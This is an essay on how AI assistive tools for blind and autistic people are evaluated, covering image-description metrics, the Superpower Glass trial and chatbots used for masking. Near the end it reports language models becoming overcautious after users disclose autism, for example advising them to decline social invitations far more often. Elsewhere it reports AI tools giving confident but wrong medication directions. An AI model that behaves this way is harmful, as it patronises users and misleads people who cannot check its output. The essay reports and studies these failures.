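Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a yellow raincoat crouching beside a boy on a beach. Three blind people want it described: a customer of the woman's online raincoat shop, the boy's father, and the woman herself, who is choosing a profile picture. A worker following the COCO instructions might have written the reference "A woman in a yellow coat kneels beside a child on a beach". The table gives the number of words in each description that match this reference, the simplest part of BLEU.

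| For whom | Description | Matching words |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | A woman in a yellow coat with a child on a beach | 11 of 12 |
| The customer | The raincoat is yellow with a hood and two large front pockets | 2 of 12 |
| The father | Your son is smiling but he has a graze on his knee | 2 of 12 |
| The woman | Your eyes are half shut and there is a bin behind you | 1 of 12 |

All four descriptions are accurate, but the one written with no particular reader in mind easily ranks first. Adding more reference descriptions would not help much unless their writers knew who was asking.

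Current vision-language models can answer questions about a picture, so a blind customer could ask about pockets, but a blind person is less likely to ask about a bin they don't know is there. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) tests a system that tries to anticipate users' questions. The model is given an image but not the question a blind person really asked about it, and its description succeeds if it answers that question. The user's question sets the standard, although researchers decided whether each description met it.

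### Newer metrics and AI judges

Later metrics do somewhat better. *ContextRef* (2023) tested metrics that need no references, including some that take context into account. Most correlated positively with human ratings, but their scores often failed to reflect fundamental changes the researchers made to the examples. *CANVAS* (2026) cites research in which automatic metrics only weakly captured blind people's preferences among AI-written descriptions.

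Developers now also use vision-language models as judges. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested two such judges on audio description, an account of a video spoken during pauses in its soundtrack. For 433 YouTube videos, a sighted professional wrote the descriptions and a blind colleague checked that they made sense without the picture. Seven blind and low-vision people then each rated an AI version and the professional version of four videos, without knowing which was which. They preferred the professional version 53.6% of the time.

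One AI judge compared the AI version with the professional script. Its accuracy scores correlated at −0.264 with the listeners' ratings. The other judge used the video and a transcript instead of the script. Its scores correlated with the listeners' ratings at 0.244 for accuracy, 0.415 for clarity and 0.583 for descriptiveness. Neither accuracy correlation differed significantly from zero, and the 28 ratings came from only seven people. Still, the second judge's scores predicted how descriptive blind people found the narration, which is a clear advance on the metrics of 2022.

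The first judge had penalised correct details that the professionals left out. Involving a blind writer improves a reference, but it still reflects one choice of what to mention. The listeners' accuracy ratings had a different weakness because, according to Venugopalan and colleagues, people who can't see the video judge accuracy by whether the narration is plausible and consistent. The researchers therefore had sighted raters check descriptions against the video and blind listeners judge whether the result worked as a narrative.

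For *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) first asked six blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions of streets and other places. The criteria included how afraid a description made them feel and whether they could act on it. Participants wanted distances in metres or steps, and disliked vague warnings to watch out for cars. For the full dataset, however, the researchers used 25 sighted annotators, because collecting ratings from blind people on that scale raised safety and recruitment problems.

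Sighted annotators can't report a blind pedestrian's fear, so the researchers had them check for physical hazards and invented details instead. Checks on the accuracy of directions and distances replaced the question "can I act on this?" These proxies are sensible, and sighted people can check them better than blind people can. But a description could pass every check and still leave someone too frightened to cross the road. In a small study, *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), blind and low-vision participants found the instructions less useful than sighted participants did, and one called some of them wordy or condescending.

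Blind people can also help decide what a system is for before anyone builds it. In a study reported by Georgia Tech (2026), researchers asked five blind and low-vision school students and two teachers what an AI assistant for a music-coding program should do. The students wanted help navigating the program and locating mistakes, without the assistant doing the work for them. A test that rewarded the assistant for producing a finished song would favour a design these students did not want.

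### Errors that the user cannot check

In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed US adults with and without disabilities online, by phone or in American Sign Language. All the disabled participants used AI at least occasionally. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analyse the answers of 622 people who used AI to describe images or read text, 290 of whom were blind or low-vision. Of these 290, 51% did so at least once a day. Reading text was the most common purpose (93%), and 78% used AI to describe photographs.

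Among blind and low-vision users, 21% said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users with or without disabilities. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people use AI for more serious matters, such as medical and financial documents, and are less able to check its output. Blind people also use AI far more often. Only 9% of sighted users used it daily, so we can't tell from the survey how much riskier each description is for a blind person.

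Disabled users were slightly more likely than nondisabled users to call the descriptions mostly accurate (59% versus 52%). This may be because they are better at using the tools, or because they miss more errors. *CANVAS* cites a study in which blind people trusted captions too much when the wording sounded certain.

One participant asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mistake was obvious because the medication was for the skin, but the participant might well have believed an instruction to apply it four times a day instead of twice. Errors can also be embarrassing. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) mentions blind people's worry that an app will misread the sign on a toilet door.

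Hu, Yan and colleagues argue in *Position* (May 2026) that these conditions call for a different objective for AI agents, which plan and act as well as describe. Their term "accessibility alignment" means that an agent's goals, behaviour and evaluation fit the abilities, constraints and experiences of blind and visually impaired people. Besides completing the task, the agent should communicate briefly, become more cautious when it is uncertain, make mistakes easy to recover from, and let the user verify important information. It should minimise the worst-case risk as well as being helpful on average.

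Hu and colleagues would judge software that reads medicine labels by its accuracy on critical details such as the dose, how often it invents such details, whether it declines to answer when it should, and whether asking for another photograph solves the problem. They would no longer rely on the share of characters or answers it gets right.

A simple calculation shows why checking matters so much:

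expected cost = p × [d × C₁ + (1 − d) × C₂]

Here p is the probability of an error, d is the probability that the user notices it, C₁ is the harm from an error the user notices, and C₂ is the harm from one the user acts on. Suppose the software misreads 2% of labels, and a noticed error causes 1 point of harm and an unnoticed one 100. The expected harm per label is about 0.22 points for a sighted user who notices 90% of errors and about 1.6 points, more than seven times as high, for a blind user who notices 20% with the same software.

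The software should still answer in some cases where it has doubts. If phoning a pharmacist counts as a loss of 2 points for the blind user, the software should answer only when the chance of error is below about 2.5%. If it is the middle of the night and the alternative is a loss of 20 points, the limit rises to about 25%, provided the software makes the uncertainty clear. The right amount of caution depends on what else the user can do, which developers usually don't know. Hu and colleagues therefore want users to be able to override the agent, within conservative defaults.

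They infer blind people's needs from 778 tasks in 417 publications, using the number of tasks of each kind as a proxy. But that number also reflects what researchers chose to study, as the old focus on walking did in spinal cord injury research. The survey does support them on reading, which was both their largest category and what blind users did most.

### The people in the picture

An image description can serve a blind user well and still wrong the person it describes. How a model describes people depends partly on the rules researchers wrote for their annotators, and these rules conflict. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* allowed "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl" only when it was clear that the word applied. *Crossmodal-3600* (2022) preferred "girl" to "child" or "person" because it is more informative. *This is my unicorn, Fluffy* (2022) told annotators to write only "person"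 and leave out gender, age and attractiveness, partly because software would replace that word later. A model trained on such captions could follow a rule that researchers adopted partly for convenience, and a blind user could mistake it for a considered policy.

Companies have also restricted what descriptions include about people. When Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, citing public concern and unclear regulation, its automatic alt text stopped naming people. In 2022 Microsoft began withdrawing tools that guessed emotion, gender and age from faces, because of privacy and the risk of discrimination, but it kept them for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. In 2023 OpenAI limited how its image-reading version of GPT-4 could describe people, although blind users of the app Be My Eyes had asked to know what faces looked like, including their own. OpenAI was concerned about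 privacy, the laws on analysing faces, and biased answers. Bias was a known problem with such models. Hessel and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP wrongly placed images of men in categories related to crime.

The best argument for describing faces is equal access. A sighted person looking at a group photograph can see who is smiling, who is old and who uses a wheelchair. Withholding this from a blind viewer does little to protect the privacy of the people in the photograph, since everyone else can still see it. The argument is weaker for naming strangers, because a sighted passer-by can't do that either. The father in the earlier example only needs the software to recognise his son. It could do this using a list of people who have agreed to be recognised, or whose parents have agreed for them, without identifying anyone else on the beach.

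Race and disability are harder to describe because software often has to infer them from appearance. A blind person may have good reason to ask whether everyone on a conference panel is white. "Five people with light skin" mostly answers that question without stating how the five identify. "A man holding a white cane" is likewise safer than "a blind man", since some people who use canes have partial sight. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses AI judges to score how models describe disabled people, including whether they stereotype them. The judges' scores closely matched those of human annotators, so it matters who the annotators are. Disabled people, including those in such pictures, are better placed than most to recognise a stereotype.

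Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers not censor descriptions "without the user's consent". This protects blind people from decisions made on their behalf, but it doesn't address the consent of the person photographed. Hu and colleagues do include bystanders among the privacy risks, along with medical records and home interiors.

Both sides have an interest in keeping images private. In the survey, 60% of description users said they would rather have AI than a human read sensitive material if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users would if the tool shared them with a technology company. Software that runs entirely on the phone would keep both a user's bank statement and a stranger's face off a company's servers.

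## Emotion-reading glasses for autistic children: goals set by parents and clinicians

Autistic children usually get assistive technology because a parent or clinician thinks they need it, whereas a blind adult who asks an app about a photograph has decided for herself what she wants to know. The parent or clinician often also judges whether the technology has worked. Superpower Glass, developed at Stanford University, is a well-documented example. It ran on Google Glass, a spectacle frame with a small built-in computer, camera and display, and labelled the expressions of the people the child was looking at.

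### How the glasses labelled a face

The camera sent video to a phone, where software searched each frame for a face. When it found one, a green box lit up at the edge of the child's view. A classifier then assigned the face to one of eight categories: happy, sad, angry, scared, surprised, disgusted, "meh" or neutral. The child saw a matching emoji, heard the word, or both. Parents could watch the recordings with the child afterwards.

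*Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* (Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers taught the classifier its categories using public databases of labelled faces and pictures from their own laboratory, then spent about five minutes adapting it to each family member. The software also compared each expression with the same person's neutral face. According to the developers' account in IEEE Spectrum, *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids "See" Emotions*, this kept it from treating a grandfather's furrowed brow as permanent anger.

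The green box is based on the assumption that looking at faces is an improvement. The developers added it to show children when the software had lost track of someone, and only later saw it as part of the therapy. It is also a rough measure of looking, because the camera points wherever the head points. A boy who faces his mother while studying her earrings gets the green box, but one who listens closely while looking at the floor does not. Haber, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *A Wearable Social Interaction Aid for Children with Autism*, acknowledge that the system measures face-to-face contact rather than eye contact, although Stanford University wrote on a recruitment page that it recorded "the amount and type of eye contact".

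The eight categories come from the psychologist Paul Ekman's work, which treats a few emotions as universal and recognisable from the face. Other psychologists dispute this. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. The glasses can therefore identify an expression correctly and still mislabel the emotion. The developers renamed contempt "meh" to make it child-friendly, but to most children "meh" means indifference.

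The classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight categories. But its labels could mislead a child about rare expressions. Suppose a mother looks angry in 20 of every 1,000 moments the software labels, and its errors are spread evenly across the seven wrong categories. It would correctly label about 14 of the 20 angry faces, but it would also label about 39 of the other 980 as angry, so only about 27% of its "angry" labels would be right. The real figure depends on which expressions the software confuses, and it would be higher in a game where people act out emotions on request.

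Daniels and colleagues sent an early version of the glasses home with 14 families. Ten of the 14 children spotted mistakes, and six parents said they had exaggerated their expressions so that the software would recognise them. This meant their children were partly learning to read expressions made for the software.

### The randomised trial

The main evidence is a trial by Voss, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), *Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*. They enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, 63 of them boys, and randomly assigned 40 to use the glasses. All 71 were already receiving applied behaviour analysis (ABA), usually for 15 to 20 hours a week. ABA is a therapy that breaks skills into steps and rewards the child for performing them. The researchers asked families in the glasses group to add four 20-minute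 sessions a week for six weeks.

The sessions consisted of free play and two games. In one, the child tried to provoke an expression in a relative, for instance by telling a joke. In the other, a parent acted out an emotion and the child guessed it.

Voss and colleagues fitted a model to each outcome, which in simplified form is

score = a + b × weeks + c × group + d × weeks × group

where group is 1 for children with the glasses and 0 for the others. The number b is the weekly change without the glasses, and d is the additional weekly change with them. Because there were four main outcomes, and each gave chance another opportunity to produce a positive result, the researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0125, a quarter of the usual 0.05.

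| Measure | Where the score comes from | Glasses compared with no glasses, after six weeks | Glasses group six weeks later, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vineland socialisation scale | Parents' reports of everyday social behaviour | 4.58 points better, significant | No longer significantly better |
| Social Responsiveness Scale | Parents' answers to 65 questions | Better, not significant | Significantly better |
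| NEPSY-II affect recognition | The child's answers about photographs of faces | Better, not significant | No significant gain reported |
| Emotion Guessing Game | The child's names for expressions a researcher acts out | Better, not significant | Significantly better |

The Vineland scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so 4.58 points is a modest difference. The children with glasses gained about three points, and the comparison group declined by roughly 1.6 points, which accounts for about a third of the difference. The last column has no comparison group, because children in that group could start using the glasses after six weeks. Voss and colleagues say the later improvements may reflect practice with the tests.

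The glasses were supposed to teach children to recognise expressions, but neither test of that skill showed a significant benefit over ABA alone. The trial may have been too small to detect one, as Voss and colleagues estimate that it needed about twice as many participants.

Outside researchers found other problems. In *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say*, Furfaro (2019) reports that 35 of the 71 children dropped out, 19 of them before the six weeks were over. Parents knew whether their child had the glasses, which could have changed how they saw the child's behaviour. The psychologist Connie Kasari told Furfaro that most autistic children can already recognise emotions but find it hard to use the context to work out how to respond.

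The developers don't know why the glasses might help. In IEEE Spectrum, they list the emotion labels, the green box and the extra time with family as possible causes. The trial gives some reason to take the last one seriously. Families chose the guessing game in about 40% of sessions, more than any other activity. In that game the parent picked the emotion and recorded the answer, so the classifier played no part, and a pack of cards with emotions written on them might have worked as well.

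### Who chose the outcomes and who scored them

The researchers chose all four main outcomes and designed the Emotion Guessing Game. Several of them, including the project's leader, Dennis Wall, had a pending patent on the glasses and planned to license it to Cognoa, which Wall had founded. A coordinator who did not know which children had the glasses recorded the scores, but this could not remove bias from answers that parents had already given.

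On the Social Responsiveness Scale, scores below 60 indicate typical development and higher scores indicate more social impairment, so a child improves by seeming less autistic to a parent. In the home study by Daniels and colleagues, which had no comparison group, the average score fell by about seven points. The largest fall, 11 points, was on the part of the scale that covers autistic mannerisms, such as repetitive movements, which the glasses did not address. The children may have become generally calmer, or their parents may have started to see them more favourably. Either way, less hand-flapping would have counted as an improvement, even if flapping had never bothered the child.

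Parents in the home study also reported what had changed when their child was not wearing the glasses. Twelve of the 14 reported more eye contact and 11 reported better recognition of emotions, but only seven reported more social interaction and only two reported more spontaneous conversation. How well the glasses seemed to work depends heavily on which of these changes the researchers treated as the goal.

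The researchers also asked the children in that study about the equipment, including whether the technology was "cool", whether it got hot and which games they liked. Twelve of the 14 said they would want to use the glasses in social settings outside the home, which suggests they were interested in them. The published list of questions includes none about whether the children had wanted to look at faces more, whether doing so was tiring or whether they had made a friend.

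Children had some influence on the design after the purpose of the glasses was fixed. They chose the name, and *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* describes early sessions in which autistic children and their parents helped design the interface.

### What became of the glasses

In February 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the glasses "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not approval. Stanford licensed the technology exclusively to Cognoa, according to Muoio's *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa*. A second trial was meant to find out why the glasses worked by comparing a version that encouraged looking at faces with one that taught emotions. Both main outcomes were again parents' ratings. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* lists the trial as terminated,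 with 20 participants. It ran from September 2019 to July 2020, according to the trial-tracking site Syfrah. The pandemic may have been why it was terminated, but neither site gives a reason.

Google then abandoned the hardware (McGraw Hill, *Google Says Goodbye to Google Glass*, 2023). The therapy does not appear to have gone on sale. Cognoa now markets Canvas Dx, software that helps doctors diagnose autism. In January 2026, Cognoa and The Ability Center announced the software's introduction in Saudi Arabia.

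Other developers have pursued similar aims. Sahin, Keshav and colleagues (2018), in *Second Version of Google Glass as a Wearable Socio-Affective Aid*, tested smartglasses from the company Brain Power with autistic children and considered their use in schools. More recently, *Echo-Teddy* (2025) presented a preliminary design for a social robot for autistic students, based on a large language model. Such a robot can hold a conversation, unlike the glasses, but its developers must still decide what the conversation should achieve.

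### The case for the glasses

Many autistic children want friends and don't know why other children avoid them. Adults can make a school much more welcoming, but they can't make every child patient. A girl has to notice that her joke has annoyed someone before she can choose whether to stop, apologise or carry on. Recognising emotions may matter more when she has to deal with employers and landlords. On this view, teaching the skill early serves whatever goals the child will have as an adult.

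The developers also built the glasses because behavioural therapy is expensive and can involve a long wait. Haber and colleagues report waits of up to 18 months, and Voss and colleagues put the cost at $40,000 to $60,000 per child per year. A device that families could use at home would reach children who were getting no therapy. Children could also practise with the people they live with, which matters because skills learned in a clinic often don't carry over to ordinary life.

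The glasses were a fairly gentle intervention. Haber and colleagues intended them as "a learning tool, not a prosthesis", so the child would stop wearing them after a few weeks. The trial schedule was 80 minutes of play a week, 60 with relatives and 20 with the child's ABA therapist, a small addition to the 15 to 20 hours of ABA the children already received. In the home study, 13 of 14 parents said the family had spent more good time together.

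Some parents described a sudden change. Donji Cullenbine told NBC Boston that she had tried for years to get her nine-year-old son, Alex, to look at her, and that he started doing so within two weeks of first using the glasses. Another parent wrote to the developers, "My son is looking into my face." This is a large benefit for a parent who has doubted whether their child notices them at all.

These accounts come from the most enthusiastic families, and the developers describe a small group of "light switch" participants. But a therapy can be worth offering even if it doesn't help everyone. If a quarter of children gained a lot and the rest lost only a few hours, many parents would reasonably try it.

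### What coaching felt like to one autistic adult

M. Kelter, an autistic writer, learned many of the skills that such devices teach. In *The Trouble With "Social Coaching" Tech for Autism*, a response to a conversation-coaching watch from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kelter describes memorising gestures and small talk as a teenager, then learning from therapists how to interpret eye contact and make it by counting. The coaching enabled Kelter to get through a conversation, but this took so much concentration that Kelter felt absent from it, like "a marionette that could move in the approved ways", and ended up exhausted, lonely and full of self-hatred.

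Kelter's account shows how a trial could record success while the person got worse. Better small talk and more eye contact would raise a parent's rating, and none of the four main outcomes in the trial by Voss and colleagues included the child's own account of tiredness or self-acceptance. Tiredness and loss of self-acceptance may also take years to appear. Kelter thinks autistic adults can recognise them earlier than children or clinicians because they have lived through the consequences.

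Kelter describes one person's experience and says that other autistic people may feel differently. The coaching also came from therapists and involved a lot of performance, whereas the glasses mainly taught children to interpret other people. A child might be relieved to be told that a face is angry. The green box is closer to what Kelter objects to, because it encourages the child to behave in a certain way. Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Agency of Autistic Children in Technology Research*, mention a theory that autistic people feel others' emotions too strongly, which makes contact uncomfortable. If this is true of a child, looking away is a way of coping, and a device that discourages it could make conversation harder.

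### The double empathy problem

The developers illustrate their work with a story about Jimmy, an autistic boy who is putting cutlery back in its drawer, piece by piece, while his mother rushes to make dinner. She starts to shout. With the glasses on, he learns that her face is angry and considers whether to stop, but no device helps his mother understand why the order of the cutlery matters to him.

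Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argued in 2012 that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, the difficulty is mutual, because each has trouble imagining the other's experience. He called this the double empathy problem. The usual account attributes the misunderstanding to the autistic person and treats the non-autistic person's reading as correct.

Experiments give good support to half of this idea, that non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic people. In 2016 Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as hearing a joke, and asked non-autistic viewers to work out which event it was. The viewers did worse with the autistic people. Other viewers rated the two groups' reactions as equally expressive for three of the four events, so a lack of expression does not fully explain the difference.

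Non-autistic people also judge autistic people quickly and harshly. In a 2017 study listed in *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (2024), Noah Sasson and colleagues showed observers brief recordings of autistic and non-autistic people. The observers formed worse impressions of the autistic people and were less willing to talk to them. The difference disappeared when observers read only a transcript. This suggests that observers were not put off by what the autistic people said, and that knowing when someone is angry would not have solved the problem.

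The idea also holds that autistic people understand each other better than they understand non-autistic people. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this by having adults pass a story from person to person in nine chains of eight. The all-autistic chains preserved the story as well as the all-non-autistic ones, and the mixed chains lost more of it. In 2025 the researchers published a larger test with 311 people, in which the mixed chains did not do significantly worse. This casts doubt on the claim that mixed groups communicate less effectively, at least when retelling a story. Autistic people again passed on information as well as non-autistic people did, which is hard to reconcile with a general deficit in communication.

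None of these experiments involved children learning to read expressions, so they can't show that such lessons are useless. A child may benefit from understanding a non-autistic teacher even if the teacher is equally bad at understanding the child. But the experiments weaken the case for treating the child as the only one who needs to learn. They also suggest that if autistic people's reactions look different to human viewers, a classifier trained on standard databases may do worse on an autistic parent or sibling.

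### Robots for autistic children

The developers of Superpower Glass, like many other researchers, set the goal before consulting autistic people. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) reviews 142 papers on robots for autistic people, published from 2016 to 2022. In 122 of them (86%), the robot was for diagnosis or treatment, which included training in social skills. Most studies left autistic people out of the design stage, and nearly a fifth didn't include their perspectives at any stage. Rizvi, who is autistic, says in UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* that nearly 90% of the researchers had not asked autistic people whether they needed the robots.

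The review found signs that this affected the designs. Earlier research had suggested that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, but only 13.9% of the studies used such robots. Many of the human-looking robots acted as mentors to the child. Of the studies that reported ages, 86% included no adults, so most had no participants who could describe, as Kelter did, what years of social training had been like.

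Rizvi and her colleagues counted a paper as following the medical model if its robot provided diagnosis, therapy or skills training. The count therefore reliably shows what researchers were trying to do, but not whether any child was worse off for it. Some autistic people want this kind of help. Rizvi cites research in which autistic adults expressed interest in developing social skills, and recommends supporting them while also teaching other people to accept different ways of communicating.

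Spiel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about technology for autistic children more generally. They found that the children were a "secondary audience" for technology whose purposes other people had set, and that few projects started from the children's own interests. Because researchers had trouble communicating with the children directly, they often relied on parents or carers to report the children's experiences.

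### When a parent decides for the child

Parents have to make many decisions before their child is able to. A six-year-old can't weigh the effort of learning to read faces against how much it might help her in a job interview, and if her parents wait until she is 18 so that she can choose for herself, some skills may be harder to learn. Parents also know things that a researcher with a questionnaire doesn't, such as whether their son comes home from school in tears.

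In the trial, however, parents not only chose the treatment but also scored two of its four main outcomes, and they were the people the children learned to look at. A mother who is delighted that her son looks at her face has benefited too, and she may find it hard to separate her own benefit from his. Her rating would be more informative alongside one from her son, and a trial that collected both could show how often parents and children disagree.

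Most children aged 6 to 12 can answer simple questions about what they find hard and what they would like to change. One boy might want to know when his sister is joking, which the glasses could help with. Another might want the other children to leave him alone at lunch, and the glasses would be little use for that. Researchers could ask children these questions before they use the glasses and again afterwards, and include questions about tiredness and friends.

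A child who speaks little can still object by taking the glasses off. Families in the trial used them on an average of 12 of the 24 requested days, and Voss and colleagues suggest that parents, children or both may have lost interest. In the home study, five of the 14 families used rewards to get the child to take part. Rewards can help a child through something unfamiliar, but they also make it harder to tell whether he wants to continue. If the researchers had recorded who ended each session and why, they would have had some evidence of the children's views.

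The child's refusal should probably count for more when the benefit is uncertain and the treatment mainly makes others more comfortable, and for less when the treatment prevents serious harm. Social coaching can fall anywhere in this range, from teaching a child to notice that a stranger is threatening to teaching them to hold a grandmother's gaze at dinner, which is mostly a courtesy to her.

### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

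In the European Union, whether a device like this is legal in schools can depend on whether it counts as therapy. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the purpose is medical or relates to safety. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, including their limited reliability and the way expressions vary between cultures and situations. These concerns are also among the objections to the eight categories in the glasses.

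In a classroom, the glasses would infer the emotions of the teacher and the other pupils, so a school that supplied them would need the ban's medical exception. The ban does not apply at home, but the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and generally requires those who deploy it to inform the people exposed to it.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret the medical exception narrowly. They limit therapeutic uses to products with a CE mark indicating that they meet EU requirements for medical devices. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it, which can be to treat a condition or to compensate for a disability.

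Suppose two companies make identical glasses. One presents them as a treatment for social deficits in autism and obtains the CE mark. The other sells them as an everyday aid, after consulting autistic teenagers who say they would like an occasional hint about a teacher's expression but don't want treatment. A school could use the first company's product but probably not the second's. The rule protects pupils from emotion monitoring by their schools, but it also gives developers a reason to describe autism as a medical problem and does not require them to ask autistic pupils what they want.

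A teenager who bought the second pair herself might still be able to wear it to school, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But her school could not lend her the same pair without risking a breach of the Act.

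## Chatbots that help autistic adults sound non-autistic: when the user's goal is the norm

Many autistic adults ask chatbots to make their writing sound less autistic, often because colleagues have taken their usual way of writing as rude. They choose this goal themselves, unlike the children who wore Superpower Glass, whose parents and clinicians chose the goal for them. Some users want help with masking, which means hiding autistic traits to pass as non-autistic. Their own goal is normalisation, so a developer who follows their wishes will serve the non-autistic norm.

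### What people use the chatbots for

In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr. The largest group of benefits, 86 of 239 coded excerpts, concerned translating between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating.

Some users pasted in blunt drafts and asked for politer versions. One wanted to tell a colleague that three messages in a week had produced only a vague promise and that people who relied on the system were furious. ChatGPT rewrote this as a calm explanation that the user's part of the system was working and the colleague needed to take the lead. Other users pasted in messages they had received to check for sarcasm or hidden meanings, or rehearsed difficult conversations.

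Some of this help isn't masking. Rewriting an email changes how the sender comes across, but explaining a message only tells the reader what someone else probably meant, and she can still reply however she likes. *TwIPS* (2024), by Rukhshan Haroon and Fahad Dogar, describes a texting app that helped with both. The eight autistic people who tried it found it a convenient way to get clarification, and it made some of them think about how they wrote.

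The posts also include complaints. One person ended up running every email through ChatGPT, until "it was literally just computer algorithms interacting with people through me", and called this "the ultimate masking". Ma and colleagues think success made the problem worse, because each smooth exchange strengthened the user's belief that their own voice was inadequate. Other people were relieved that they could keep up a professional tone without the usual exhaustion, and that they didn't have to mask with ChatGPT itself, because it never took offence.

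The posts can't show how common either experience is. Ma and colleagues could not verify that the writers were autistic, or that ChatGPT had not written some of the posts. People who find writing difficult are probably missing from the sample.

### A chatbot compared with a human helper

*It's the only thing I can trust* (Jang, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compared workplace advice from GPT-4 with advice from a person. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is little guide to how good a chatbot's advice is today. It is more useful as evidence of how users and experts judge such advice.

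Eleven autistic workers aged 20 to 50 brought their own questions about communication at work. Each had four text conversations of up to ten minutes, two with GPT-4 and two with a graduate student who had three years of work experience and had consulted a job coach. The researchers told participants that both were chatbots so that they would feel free to criticise. Participants rated each conversation from 1 to 7.

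| Question | GPT-4 | Human helper |
|---|---|---|
| How helpful were the responses? | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| How well did it understand you? | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Would you use it in future? | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| How dependable is it? | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 overall. It had given longer and slightly faster answers than the student, so the researchers matched length and speed for the last five participants. The gap in helpfulness did not shrink in that group, where GPT-4 scored 5.67 and the student 3.44.

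Much of what participants liked had little to do with the content of the advice. Nine mentioned the clear layout, seven the speed and six the privacy. The student often asked follow-up questions, which put seven people off, whereas GPT-4 guessed at the context and answered straight away. Four people worried about those guesses. Five participants said they had no one to rely on for this kind of advice, and one described her husband's reactions as "pretty hurtful". The study can't show whether they would have preferred GPT-4 to an experienced job coach.

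A counsellor and job coach who directs a training programme for autistic students then read the transcripts. She often found GPT-4's advice similar to her own, for example when it told someone to keep written records of a conflict with a supervisor. But it also told people to be approachable without explaining how, and she pointed out that non-autistic people would take this to include eye contact, which many autistic people find hard. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* (2024) gives another example. When someone wanted to make friends, the chatbot advised them to walk up to people and start talking. The coach also thought GPT-4 was too optimistic, because it prepared people to ask a supervisor for adjustments but not for the supervisor to refuse.

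She also objected when GPT-4 encouraged someone to embrace their unique qualities, because many autistic people have found that being themselves at work causes problems. So she faulted some of the advice for assuming that users could behave like non-autistic people, and some for underestimating the problems they can face when they don't.

Jang and colleagues see this as a conflict of values, in which participants wanted support that took their side while a job coach has to teach a workable degree of conformity. The coach's objections fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that participants judged the advice by how it read and she judged it by what would happen when someone followed it. Nobody checked what did happen, but the researchers could have found out whose judgment was better by contacting participants a month later.

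### Telling the model that the user is autistic

Only two participants told GPT-4 that they were autistic, and it still recommended masking after that, though less than before. Two 2026 studies measured the effect of such information on a larger scale.

*Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) collected 345,000 responses from six models, all now superseded, to everyday dilemmas based on stereotypes about autism. In some versions, the user disclosed being autistic. When users asked whether to accept a social invitation, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4% of the time if they said they were autistic and 15.5% of the time if they didn't mention autism. Across the six models, disclosure made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely. Most also became more likely to advise against going on dates, confronting people and trying new things.

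Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said of the cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Sometimes the same person approved of the caution in one situation and found it patronising in another. A diagnosis doesn't show what someone wants advice for, and one participant wanted to be able to tell the model the purpose, such as self-understanding or getting on better with non-autistic people.

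In *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, Gupta and Buryi (2026) measured how strongly GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 encouraged masking. They combined 24 requests with four user profiles (autism, ADHD, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD). Two language models scored the answers from 0 (no encouragement to mask) to 4.

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 0.78 | 0.56 |
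| The request and the user's profile | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| The request, the profile and instructions that included not recommending masking | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The scores are low partly because only one of the four request categories was about acting normal. The profile alone barely changed the scores, and the instructions reduced them by 36 to 44%.

In one request, an imaginary worker whose boss kept saying "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without instructions, both models gave practical tips. With the instructions, both rejected the goal, and one proposed "a translation system" for turning the boss's hints into something concrete.

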